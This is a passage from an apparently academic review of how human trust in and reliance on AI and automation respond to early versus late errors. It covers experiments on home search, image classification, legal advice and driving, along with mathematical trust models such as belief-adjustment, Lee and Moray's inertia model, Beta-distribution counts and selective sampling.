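In all these experiments, the good or bad start and the later evidence came in a single sitting. *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) spread them over three sessions, two days apart. In each session, the 201 participants did two searches for a home that met a list of requirements, such as a maximum rent. Only one of 12 listings met them all. Participants could look through the listings themselves or press a button for a suggestion from an intelligent system, and they earned a small bonus for finding the right home. They could open a suggested listing to check it, so spotting an error took no special expertise.

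Within a session, the system was either right both times or wrong both times. This gave eight possible sequences over the week, with 24 to 26 people in each. Participants answered a 12-question trust scale at the end of every session.

People whose system was right only in the first session had higher average trust over the week than people whose system was right only in the last session (p = 0.013). When two sessions were good, the timing of the bad one made no detectable difference. Among people who had a bad session followed by two good ones, trust rose after the second session and again after the third, although Tolmeijer and colleagues had predicted that it wouldn't recover.

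Averages over the week have the same weakness as averages over the insect photographs. Someone who just reported the system's success rate so far would give an average rating of 61% if only the first session was good and 11% if only the last one was. The same person would average 89% if only the last session was bad and 39% if only the first one was, but the real ratings showed no such gap, so the participants can't simply have been keeping a tally. Their ratings probably depended heavily on the session they had just finished.

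Another way to look for a lasting effect is to compare people who had the same second and third sessions but different first ones. The system was right in the final session for four of the groups. The published percentages imply how many of the people who opened its suggestion in the very last search went on to submit it:

| Second and third sessions | Good first session | Bad first session |
|---|---|---|
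| Right, then right | 16 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Wrong, then right | 13 of 14 | 11 of 15 |

Overall, 29 of 32 people submitted the suggestion after a good first session, and 24 of 33 did after a bad one. A bad start may still have made people a little more reluctant to follow the system four days later, but in groups this small, the difference could be chance. Even after a bad start, most people who opened the final suggestion accepted it.

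### Which users are most affected?

People's attitudes toward AI might matter as well as their expertise. Someone who already fears AI might react more strongly to a bad start, and an enthusiast might be more easily won over by a good one. Nourani, Hashky and Ragan (2024), in *User Profiling in Human-AI Design*, tested this with 376 people, who used an AI video-search tool to check whether kitchen staff had followed a set of rules. The tool worked well for four of the rules and badly for four others. Some participants' lists began with the rules the tool handled well, and the rest began with those it handled badly.

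Before starting, participants filled in questionnaires about their personality, knowledge of AI and feelings about it. A clustering algorithm then sorted them into 194 "AI skeptics", who were more anxious and negative about AI, and 182 "AI optimists", who were more accepting of it and knew more about it.

People who had a good start with the tool worked faster and made more mistakes, and the researchers detected no difference in this between sceptics and optimists. Sceptics and optimists did differ in how they judged the tool's strong points. After a good start, sceptics tended to underestimate these more than optimists did, but the direct comparison fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The researchers also tested seven outcomes. If the tests were independent, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one significant result even if attitudes did not change the effect of a good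 or bad start.

Sceptics also reported less fear of AI after the task than before it. Nourani and colleagues suggest that the sceptics' fears may have come from a lack of experience. But the algorithm had sorted people partly by how much fear they reported on the first questionnaire. People with unusually high scores tend to score closer to the average when they answer again, even if nothing has changed, so some of the drop would probably have happened without the tool.

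Tolmeijer and colleagues found that age and an affinity for technology had small effects on how trust developed, but they detected no effect of gender, education or a general tendency to trust. The difference between the insect experts and the novices was clearer than any of these results, and probably came from how many errors each group could spot.

### What replicates?

The kitchen experiment repeated an earlier one by some of the same researchers, who had also found that people make more mistakes after a good start. So the result has held up, at least with the same software and much the same task.

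The effect on trust has not been as stable. The three experiments with coloured squares used the same sequence of reliabilities, but they produced three different patterns:

| Experiment | Feedback | Trust after a start at 100% | Trust after a start at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | No | Held up, then fell | Fell |
| Holland and colleagues | No | Flat | Flat, at about the same level |
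| Holland and Neyedli | Yes | Flat | Flat, at a lower level |

Feedback might explain why the last experiment had a different result, but neither of the other two provided it. Holland and colleagues suggest that answering before seeing the advice may have changed how people viewed that advice. In all three experiments, people's answers became more accurate when the aid was more reliable, regardless of what they said about trusting it.

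Not all experts seem to react to a bad start as the insect experts did. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, describes an experiment that varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions. The order didn't affect how readily they accepted later suggestions. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the physician experiment measured reliance, while the clearest effects among the insect experts were in their trust ratings and accuracy estimates.

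## Does one error do more damage early or late?

Suppose Elena's program labels 13 of 14 moles correctly. The error could come on the first mole, when she knows nothing else about the program, or on the last, after she has watched it succeed 13 times. Researchers have tested similar cases with legal advice, image classifiers, robots and self-driving cars. Some found that an early error damages trust more, some that a late one does, and some that timing makes no difference.

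By the Bayesian standard, an early error should lower expectations more at first, but its timing should make no difference by the end. Someone who starts with no view should expect the program to be right 50% of the time, and 33% after an error on the first mole, a fall of 17 percentage points. Someone who has seen 13 successes should expect 93%, and 87.5% after an error on the last mole, a fall of only 6 points. After all 14 moles, with one error each, both people should expect 87.5%.

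### Reliance after an early error

Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *When Algorithms Err*, ran two experiments on how a substantial error affects reliance on a predictive algorithm. People relied on the algorithm much less after an early error, and the reduction persisted. Reliance fell less, and only temporarily, when the error came after long use. The persistence is more surprising than the size of the first drop, because later correct predictions should have made the two groups' reliance similar again.

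The timing of an error no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how to use the predictions. A plausible reason is that control lets people lose some confidence in a system without abandoning it. Suppose Elena classifies 80% of moles correctly on her own, and must either adopt a program's labels or ignore them. If the program gets the first mole right and the second wrong, an ideal learner would expect it to be right 50% of the time, so she should ignore it. If it gets the first 13 right and the 14th wrong, she should expect 87.5% and keep using it. If she can instead blend the program's estimate with her own, she can give it a little less weight after an early error and a little more each time it does well. Her behaviour would then be similar in both cases, and an experiment could easily miss the difference.

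There is some other evidence that control helps. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. According to a summary of Kim's research in Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, people who can adjust how much they depend on an AI are more satisfied with it and more willing to rely on it.

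*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) measured both trust and reliance. Its 208 participants judged 14 legal cases, judging each one before and after seeing an AI's advice. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, and soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

The researchers suggest that people build up trust while a system performs well, and that this makes them more tolerant of its mistakes. Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), also reports that familiarity made people more tolerant of errors, but warns that it may not always be appropriate for trust to recover. An ideal learner would show some of this tolerance. This could also explain why trust and reliance diverged. After 12 correct labels and one mistake, Elena might rate the program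 lower because she has just seen it fail, but still follow it because it is more accurate than her own judgement.

But a significant drop in trust after early errors and a non-significant one after late errors don't prove that the drops differed. One could have just reached significance and the other just missed it. Kahr and colleagues' results also differ from Kim and colleagues' on whether the damage lasts, which matters more for first impressions than the size of the initial drop.

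### Trust after a late error

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to review 14 images that an AI system had supposedly classified. Some imagined they were military operators looking for security risks, and others imagined they were social media moderators protecting teenagers from harmful content. For each image, participants said whether they agreed with the system and then saw the correct answer.

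The system made one mistake, on the first image, on the last image or at a random point in between, or it made none. Every mistake was a false alarm, meaning that the system flagged something harmless as dangerous. A separate group of 117 people had already rated how severe various false alarms seemed, so the researchers could compare severe mistakes with mild ones. Participants rated their trust only once, after the last image, on a scale from 1 to 5:

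| Type of mistake | First image | Random position | Last image | No mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Mild | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Averaged over severe and mild mistakes, trust was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. That gap of 0.10 is small, less than the 0.14 difference between the two averages for people who saw no mistake.

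The overall effect of timing was significant (p < 0.001), but that test included people who saw no mistake, so the result partly reflects the damage done by any mistake, early or late. Among people who saw a mistake, the effect of timing was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the evidence that this effect depended on the mistake's severity was weaker (p = 0.08).

There is some evidence that a severe mistake lowers final trust more when it comes last than when it comes first, but no sign of this for mild mistakes. Among the military operators, a severe mistake on the last image led to significantly lower trust than no mistake or a mild mistake. However, the researchers don't list a significant difference between a severe mistake on the last image and one on the first, which is the most relevant comparison here. Across both roles, that gap was 0.26 points. If the groups were about the same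 size, its p-value would be roughly 0.05 before any correction for the many comparisons.

Participants' comments show that later successes can make up for an early mistake, though not for everyone. One moderator whose system got the first image wrong wrote that it "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Another participant whose system also got the first image wrong thought its later successes meant nothing because it could still make substantial mistakes.

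In Mesters's *When the AI is wrong*, people rated an AI as less trustworthy if it erred late rather than early, the opposite of what Mesters expected. The 197 participants estimated what percentage of an image was orange, which represented the amount of a reactive substance in a chemical plant. They then saw the AI's estimate, which was faulty in 10% of trials, and gave a final answer. The timing of the errors had no detectable effect on how much weight they gave the AI's advice. Mesters suggests that most participants may not have noticed the errors. That could explain the result for reliance, but it makes the difference in trust harder to explain.

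Robot studies described by Freel and colleagues also conflict. In a 2024 experiment by Luebbers and colleagues, people trusted a robot less if it failed at the end of a task than at the start or in the middle. In a 2017 study by Rossi and colleagues, set in an emergency, severe errors harmed trust more at the beginning of an interaction than at the end.

### A car that swerves

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself along 33 km of motorway. The drivers could watch YouTube videos but remained responsible for safety. The car swerved into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. For half the drivers, the first swerve came roughly two minutes into the 15-minute drive, and for the other half, it came after about ten minutes. All the drivers rated their current trust in the system aloud eight times during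 the drive, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Trust fell by an average of 30.9% after an early failure and 34.6% after a late one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.629). The researchers had predicted that the early failure would do more damage, because drivers who had used the system for longer would be better able to make sense of a failure. Among drivers who had the early failure, trust began to rise within ten seconds of the end of the second swerve and later recovered fully.

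With only 20 drivers in each group, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The results are consistent with an early failure reducing trust by about 12 percentage points more than a late one, or with a late failure reducing it by about 19 points more than an early one.

Before the early failure, every driver had also completed a practice drive and two full drives with automation, one of them in heavy rain with slight swerves. The researchers told drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, but people may still have carried over what they had learned. The lack of a timing effect here is therefore weak evidence about people who have never used such a car.

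The main results so far, leaving aside the robots, are:

| Experiment | Task | Sample | Position of error | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Using an algorithm's predictions | Two experiments | Start of use, or after long use | Reliance | Early worse and lasting, but no significant timing effect with more user control |
| Kahr and colleagues | Legal cases | 208 | Early or late in 14 cases | Trust and reliance | Trust fell after both, reliance only after early errors; both recovered |
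| Freel and colleagues | Checking image labels | 364 | First, last or random image of 14, or no error | One final trust rating | Lowest after a severe error on the last image |
| Mesters | Estimating a substance in a chemical plant | 197 | Early or late | Trust scale and weight on advice | Trust lower after a late error, no detectable difference in weight |
| Ebinger and colleagues | Simulated driving | 40 | Two swerves, early or late in the drive | Percentage fall in trust | No detectable difference |

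### How the measure can decide the answer

Two experiments by one group of robotics researchers show that whether early or late failures do more damage can depend on how trust is measured. In Desai, Medvedev and colleagues' *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012), people operated a robot that became unreliable at different points in a run, then filled out a trust questionnaire afterward. Late failures did more damage. In Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues' *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), people reported changes in their trust during the run. When the researchers added up these reports, early failures did more damage.

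The 2013 paper argues that a rating after the run hides the trust that people lose early on. It also reports that trust has inertia, so it lags behind changes in the robot's reliability. Ebinger and colleagues accept that a final rating can exaggerate the effect of a late failure, but argue that a total of the ratings given during the run has its own bias. It includes all the low ratings that people give while their trust recovers from an early failure, but few of those that would follow a late one, because the run ends first.

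Both results could come from someone who reacts to an error in exactly the same way whenever it happens. Suppose Elena's trust stands at 80 out of 100. An error costs 30 points, and she regains 10 with each correct label until she is back at 80. Over ten moles, her ratings would give these results:

| Measure | Error on the 2nd mole | Error on the 10th mole |
|---|---|---|
| Final rating | 80 | 50 |
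| Average rating | 74 | 77 |
| Fall at the error | 30 | 30 |

Elena reacts the same way whether the error comes early or late, and her rating falls by the same amount. The late error looks worse if we compare her final ratings, but the early one does if we compare her averages.

In a session of fixed length, each extra success before the error leaves room for one fewer after it. A late error therefore comes later in Elena's experience and is also fresher in her mind, and no scoring method can fully separate the two effects. An experimenter could separate them by giving the late group as many cases after the error as the early group. Ebinger and colleagues partly dealt with the problem by comparing ratings just before and just after the failure, which fairly tests the immediate damage but not how long it lasts.

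A low final rating can matter too. If Elena has to decide whether to buy the program as soon as a demonstration ends, an error on the last mole could lose the company a sale, even if her trust would have recovered by the next morning.

The difference between final and summed ratings could explain the conflict between Desai and colleagues' two experiments and some of the late-error effect that Freel and colleagues found. It doesn't explain Kim and colleagues' finding that reliance stayed low after an early error but recovered after a late one.

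### Severity, stakes and control

Timing might matter more when an error is severe. In Freel and colleagues' experiment, trust was about the same after a mild mistake as after no mistake, so the timing of a mild mistake could make little difference. But severity can't explain whether early or late errors do more damage, because late severe errors did more damage in that experiment, while early ones did more in Rossi and colleagues' study.

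Freel and colleagues also argue that people react more strongly to a severe late error when the stakes are high, because they found significant differences among the military operators but not among the moderators. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between early and late reliance in the legal cases. The direct test gave no evidence that the combined effect of severity and timing differed between the two roles (p = 0.58). The stakes were also imaginary, so nobody lost anything if the system mistook a harmless object for a threat.

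User control doesn't consistently explain when timing matters either. In the legal and chemical-plant tasks, people gave their own answer first and then decided how far to follow the advice. By Kim and colleagues' account, timing should have mattered little in both. That was true of reliance in the chemical-plant task, but in the legal task reliance fell significantly only after early errors. The amount of control may still matter, since judging a legal case and adjusting a percentage don't allow the same freedom to compromise.

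### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, which predicts when the order of evidence should matter. In the model, a person adjusts their current belief as new evidence arrives. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* applies the model to financial decisions and describes its contrast effect: the stronger a belief is, the more bad news lowers it and the less good news raises it.

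For Elena's belief B that the program is good, on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple version looks like this:

after a success: new B = B + b × (1 − B)

after an error: new B = B − a × B

The numbers a and b set how strongly she reacts to errors and successes. Suppose she starts at 0.5, each error removes 40% of her belief (a = 0.4), and each success closes 20% of the gap between her belief and certainty (b = 0.2). The model and the ideal learner then respond very differently to one error in 14 moles:

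| | Belief before and after the error | Belief after all 14 moles |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal learner, error first | 50% → 33% | 87.5% |
| Ideal learner, error last | 93% → 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Belief-adjustment model, error first | 50% → 30% | 96% |
| Belief-adjustment model, error last | 97% → 58% | 58% |

The exact figures depend on the invented values of a and b, but the direction of each effect is informative. An ideal learner reacts more to the early error, while a person who follows the model reacts more to the late one, because by then they have more belief to lose. The model also predicts a strong recency effect in the final belief.

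The driving experiment fits the model quite well. In the model, an error removes the same fraction of a person's belief whenever it occurs, so early and late failures should cause equal percentage falls in trust. Ebinger and colleagues measured percentages because trust rises over time, so people have more points to lose later. But their results are too imprecise to confirm that the percentages were equal.

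The model also fits the pattern in Freel and colleagues' final ratings, where only severe mistakes seemed to do more harm at the end. An earlier test of the model, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), found larger recency effects when the pieces of evidence differed more in value. A severe mistake differs more from 13 correct labels than a mild one does.

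Kahr and colleagues' reliance results fit the simple model less well, since reliance fell significantly only after early errors. Kim and colleagues' results fit even less well, because under that model a run of successes should almost erase the effect of an early error. Hogarth and Einhorn allowed for people becoming less sensitive to new evidence over a long series, which would give early evidence more influence. That could explain a lasting early effect, but it also makes the model harder to refute. Both experiments also measured reliance, while the model describes beliefs.

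Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that order effects would depend on when people are asked for a judgement. People who report their belief after every piece of mixed evidence should show recency. People who report it only at the end may combine the evidence into one impression, which can weaken recency or even produce primacy if the series is short and simple. If the evidence is complex, they will probably still process it piece by piece and should again show recency.

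The trust experiments seem to show the reverse of what the model predicts, but two of them are weak evidence against it. Late errors did more damage in Freel and colleagues' experiment and in Desai and colleagues' 2012 study, which both measured trust at the end. Early errors did more damage in Desai and colleagues' 2013 study, which collected reports throughout. But Freel and colleagues' participants had to judge every image and then saw the correct answer, so they probably updated their opinion as they went along, even though nobody asked for it. The 2013 result is a total of the reports from a whole run, not a final belief, so it doesn't test the model's prediction.

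A proper test would randomly assign people to report their trust after every case or only at the end, and show them the same error early or late. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel compared these two ways of asking in their auditing study, *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*. When all the evidence pointed the same way, its order made no significant difference. When the evidence was mixed, order mattered in one experiment only if people gave a judgement at each step, but in another it mattered with both ways of asking. So asking only at the end doesn't reliably prevent recency, the tendency to give later evidence more weight.

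Order may matter much less when people can see a system's whole record at once. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed people sequences of eight successes and failures and asked whether they would count on the next result being a success. Of the 810 people in the analysis, 274 learned that the results came from AI models predicting share prices. Each person saw every sequence both forwards and backwards, so a record with two failures near the start also appeared with them near the end.

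People relied on the AI a little over 20% of the time when most of its predictions had failed, and about 80% of the time when most had succeeded. Reversing the order of successes and failures made almost no difference on average. In a more detailed analysis, people were slightly less likely to rely on the AI after a recent streak of successes, as if they thought a failure was due.

These people were reading a list of results, not depending on a system when it failed. Elena might react differently to an error she has just had to explain to a patient. But if she can see all 14 results side by side, she doesn't have to remember the early ones, and the last one is less likely to stand out just because it is recent.

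## What could make an early belief outlast later evidence?

Kim and colleagues found that reliance stayed low after an early error, while Kahr and colleagues found that it soon recovered. Mathematical models of trust can't settle which result is more typical, but we can use them to work out how a person would have to treat later evidence if an early belief were to last.

### Trust with inertia

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an influential model of how trust changes from one use of a machine to the next. Yang and colleagues describe their experiment, in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to the automation. Participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gradually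 while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

In Lee and Moray's model, trust after a trial depends on trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred. Trust has inertia because part of its previous value carries over. Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that a fault affects trust over several trials. According to Lee and See, the largest effect is immediate and the rest fades exponentially. A later version of the model, which added operators' confidence in their own manual control, accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how they used the automation.

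Inertia, the carry-over of trust from one trial to the next, wears off too quickly to explain lasting first impressions. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) used a carry-over of about half per trial, based on Lee and Moray's work. At that rate, if an early error leaves Elena's trust 30 points below her colleague's and both then see the same labels, the gap is 15 points after one mole and less than 1 point after five. Even with a carry-over of 90%, the gap would be less than 1 point after 33 moles. A rule like this always gives the most weight to the latest evidence, so it produces a recency effect.

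### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a tally of evidence. They represent it with a Beta distribution, a probability curve confined to values between 0 and 1, and use the curve's average as their prediction:

trust = a ÷ (a + b)

after a success: new a = a + ws

after a failure: new b = b + wf

Here a is the evidence in the machine's favour and b is the evidence against it, including whatever the person believed beforehand. The weights ws and wf set how much each success and each failure counts.

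The ideal learner from Elena's first eight moles is a special case where all four numbers start at 1. Three successes give 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and five errors then give 4 ÷ 10, or 40%.

Two people can start with the same trust but hold it with different strength. Suppose Elena and her colleague both start with a trust of 0.90. Elena has only read a brochure, so she holds her belief weakly (a = 18, b = 2). Her colleague has used similar programs for years and holds the same belief strongly (a = 180, b = 20). Guo and Yang illustrate the model with ws = 20 and wf = 50, so a failure counts two and a half times as much as a success.

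| | Elena (weak belief) | Her colleague (strong belief) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After one failure | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| After five successes and five failures | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| In the long run, if the program is right half the time | 0.29 | 0.29 |

If successes and failures alternate, Elena comes within 0.05 of her long-run trust after 8 moles, while her colleague needs 66. The colleague's belief is slow to change, but it does change eventually.

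The long-run value depends only on the machine's reliability, r, and the two weights:

long-run trust = (r × ws) ÷ (r × ws + (1 − r) × wf)

With these weights, trust in a program that is right 80% of the time settles at 0.62, whatever the person thought of it beforehand. Someone whose trust stays low for years may therefore be weighing failures heavily rather than holding on to a bad first impression.

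Trust can be easier to gain than to lose, even when failures carry heavy weights. If Elena had started with a weakly held low opinion (a = 2, b = 18), one success would have raised her trust from 0.10 to 0.55, while one failure would have lowered it only to 0.03.

### How well the model fits

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in an earlier experiment. Each person used a joystick to control four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' photographs. Automated alerts, which were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, indicated whether a threat was present. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

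To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang estimated typical starting values and weights from the other 38 people. They then gave the model that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a third model, Optimo. Guo and Yang had simplified the other two models so that all three used only the record of successes and failures, and the full versions might have done better.

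The researchers think their model did well partly because most people's trust changed a lot at first and then settled. Their model keeps a running count, so a failure matters less once a person has seen many other cases. The two rival models use linear rules that don't allow for this.

Guo and Yang also sorted their participants into three types: "Bayesian decision makers," whose trust responded to the machine's performance and settled down; "oscillators," whose trust swung up and down; and "disbelievers," who reported low trust throughout. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same types among 130 people: 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. Their participants did a similar drone task with a detector that was right only 62% to 70% of the time. Both papers sorted people partly by how well the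 model predicted their ratings, so the name "Bayesian decision maker" partly describes a good fit and doesn't show that these people reason by Bayes' rule.

The average values that Chung and Yang fitted for each type still give some clues about stickiness. Multiplying a, b, ws and wf by the same factor leaves trust unchanged, so stickiness depends on the size of the starting evidence relative to the weight of one case. For the Bayesian decision makers, a and b started at a total of 360, and each success or failure added about 2. Their starting belief therefore counted for as much as roughly 160 to 190 cases, more than the 100 they then saw. A few people with very large values could have inflated these averages, and someone who keeps repeating their last rating would also appear to hold a strong belief.

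The disbelievers' averages imply that they started with a trust of about 0.18 and weighted failures 15 times as heavily as successes. A better first impression might not have helped for long, because with those weights, their trust in a detector that is right 66% of the time would eventually settle at about 0.11.

### Why the order drops out

Because a and b are running totals, final trust in Guo and Yang's model depends on how many successes and failures a person has seen, not their order. From Elena's weak start, ten successes and one failure give a = 218 and b = 52, so her trust ends at 0.81 whether the failure came first or last.

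Her 11 ratings along the way average 0.64 if the failure comes first and 0.96 if it comes last. Averaging them would again suggest an order effect, even though her final trust is the same in either order.

Lee and Moray's model gives more weight to the latest evidence, and Guo and Yang's weights every case equally, so neither can produce a primacy effect. If Elena sees the errors first, her colleague sees them last, and Elena still ends up trusting the program less than her colleague does, the later cases must have counted for less, looked different to her, gone unnoticed or never reached her.

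### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to form a judgement by adjusting too little from a starting value. A strongly held belief can act as an anchor, but it can't explain why the order of later cases matters if they all count equally. An order effect requires the impression from the first few cases to become an anchor too, so that each new case changes it less than it would if all cases counted equally.

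A small change to the model makes an early belief outlast later evidence. Suppose each case counts 20% less than the one before it, and Elena again starts with a weak belief and sees ten successes and one failure. She ends at 0.63 if the failure came first and at 0.94 if it came last. The gap would never fully close, because the weights shrink so fast that even an endless run of successes after a first failure would bring her only to 0.65.

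The insect experts who stayed distrustful after a bad start behaved somewhat like this, both in their trust and in their estimates of the classifier's accuracy. The students in Strickland and colleagues' study did the opposite, and relied on the aid's latest answers when making their forecasts.

Where later cases do count for less, the reason may be boredom rather than anchoring. Someone may pay less attention to their 35th photograph of a beetle than to their fifth. The model would look the same either way, but a rest break might cure boredom and would probably do little about an anchor.

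### Biased reading of later outputs

An early belief can also change how people interpret a later output. Lee and See describe research on trust between people in which observers interpret new behaviour through old categories, often without realising it. For example, people's initial trust in a colleague can affect how they read an ambiguous email.

Suppose Elena sees three labels that are clearly right, then four that are hard to judge, then three that are clearly wrong. After the first three she thinks well of the program, so she counts the four unclear labels as successes. Her colleague sees the same ten labels in reverse order and counts the unclear ones as errors. If both started with no view and otherwise reason like the ideal learner, Elena ends up expecting the program to be right 67% of the time and her colleague 33%. If both had ignored the unclear labels, they would have agreed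 on 50%.

This can happen only if some outputs are open to interpretation. When a laboratory tells Elena whether each mole was malignant, her opinion of the program can have little effect on how she judges its answers. Many trust experiments also give people the correct answer after each trial, so they are poorly suited to detecting this bias. There is therefore little evidence of it in automation, but it may matter more for systems that write long answers that are partly right.

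People react differently to identical outputs, but not always in a way that would preserve a first impression. In Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition task, an error by the aid lowered trust more if the participant's final answer was also wrong. Someone who trusts an aid will tend to follow its bad advice and answer wrongly, so they may lose more trust than someone who distrusts the aid, ignores the same advice and answers correctly. This should bring the two people's trust closer together.

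### Reduced checking

People who trust a system have less reason to check its work. Lee and See note that operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust may keep growing even if the automation occasionally fails.

Suppose Elena's program is right 80% of the time, but the laboratory has stopped sending her results, so she has to find the program's mistakes herself. She trusts the program, so she checks few of its labels and notices only a quarter of its errors. If she counts every label she doesn't question as correct, the program will appear to be right 95% of the time. Her distrustful colleague checks every label carefully, catches every error and gets the correct figure, 80%. Reduced checking can therefore preserve undue trust but not undue distrust.

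The result depends on how Elena treats the labels she hasn't checked. If she left them out of the count and chose at random which ones to check, she would learn more slowly than her colleague but still approach 80%.

Several experiments that Lee and See review suggest that people miss failures when they are busy. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks were poor at detecting its failures. In an earlier study, people whose only task was monitoring caught almost all failures. Repeating the busy version with experienced pilots, and with rarer faults, gave the same result. In another experiment, people who took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes became substantially better at noticing later failures.

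An operator can miss some failures and still trust a system appropriately. Lee and See cite Moray's argument that an operator with several jobs may be right to check a reliable system only now and then, because checking takes time from everything else. Chung and Yang's results show this tradeoff. Disbelievers checked the photographs themselves on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian decision makers. The disbelievers did worse at the joystick task and were not significantly better at detecting threats.

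Everyone in that experiment learned after each trial whether the detector had been right, so the disbelievers had as much evidence as anyone else. A lack of checking or feedback therefore can't explain why their trust stayed low.

### Selective sampling

Outside an experiment, someone who distrusts a system can stop using it and may never find out that it was better than they thought. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. People repeat what has worked for them, so they become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter, gives the example of restaurants, which people revisit if they liked the food and avoid if they didn't.

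Imagine 100 doctors in Elena's position, each trying a program that is right 80% of the time. They start with no view, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and keep using the program for as long as they expect it to be right at least half the time. The program gets the first mole wrong for about 20 of them. Those 20 now expect it to be right only 33% of the time, so they give up. About five more give up later, after an unlucky run. The other 75 carry on and learn that the program is right about 80% of the time.

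If the program is right only 40% of the time, every doctor will eventually stop using it, including those who saw it succeed on the first few moles, because continued use exposes its faults. But a doctor who has given up on a good program no longer sees its results. Undue distrust therefore doesn't correct itself as undue trust does, even though none of the doctors has misread any evidence.

That correction works only if the doctors notice the errors. If they check few labels, or if nobody tells them the right answer, as often happens with chatbots, they may keep trusting a bad program for a long time.

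This bias can appear even when people use a system less rather than abandon it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a learner who tries an option twice, then tries it ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. The results vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.14 and falls below zero 58.7% of the time.

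A bad early impression can last because people try an option less often when they think poorly of it, so they see fewer results that could correct their opinion. Suppose an option's true average is 0. If the first two results average +1 and a person tries it ten more times, the overall average is expected to fall to about 0.17. If the first two average −1 and the person tries it only once more, the average is expected to rise only to −0.67. The bias disappears as the number of trials grows, but this takes longer after a bad start.

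Denrell also asks whether learners who follow Bayes' rule would avoid the problem. Their beliefs are unbiased when averaged over many learners and many options. But if both the results and the options' true values are normally distributed, more than half of the learners end up with a belief below the options' average value. The average is still unbiased because most of these beliefs are only slightly low, while the fewer high beliefs are further from the average.

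### When the user can't see the system working

Whether distrust stops people from seeing further evidence depends on the kind of system. Gao and Lee distinguish automation that people can observe without relying on it from automation they can observe only while using it. An air traffic controller can see how well the radar is working even when they don't accept its information, but nobody can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter without using it.

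In their model, a person's belief about a system moves in one of two ways:

while they can see it working: new belief = belief + (true capability − belief) ÷ b1

while they can't: new belief = belief + (starting belief − belief) ÷ b0

A clear display makes b1 small, so belief quickly approaches the truth. When the system is out of sight, belief drifts back towards its starting point at a speed set by b0. Trust then follows belief with some inertia.

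People in the model compare their trust with their confidence in doing the job by hand, and they switch only when one exceeds the other by a set margin. Gao and Lee used a margin of 0.27. If Elena's confidence in her own diagnosis stays at 0.60, she will stop using the program when her trust drops below 0.33, but she won't start again until it rises above 0.87. Her trust could recover from 0.30 to 0.80 and she would still make the diagnosis herself. Reliance can therefore stay low after an early error even when trust has largely returned.

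Because belief drifts back towards its starting value, a first impression can regain influence after later evidence has weakened it. Suppose Elena thought highly of the program before using it (0.90), lost faith after some errors (0.40) and switched it off. With b0 set at 50, her belief would climb halfway back, to 0.65, in about 35 steps without any new evidence, and she might try the program again. A colleague whose starting belief was 0.30 would not have this reason to go back.

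Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, in which the automatic or manual controls sometimes developed faults. Across four conditions, the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how much people used the automatic controls. This is a good fit, but Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings by fitting them to the same data. The drift hardly mattered, as setting b0 at 50 improved the fit by 5% in one condition and not in the other three. Because each trial began in automatic mode, they had assumed that operators could always see how the automation was performing, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when operators can't see this.

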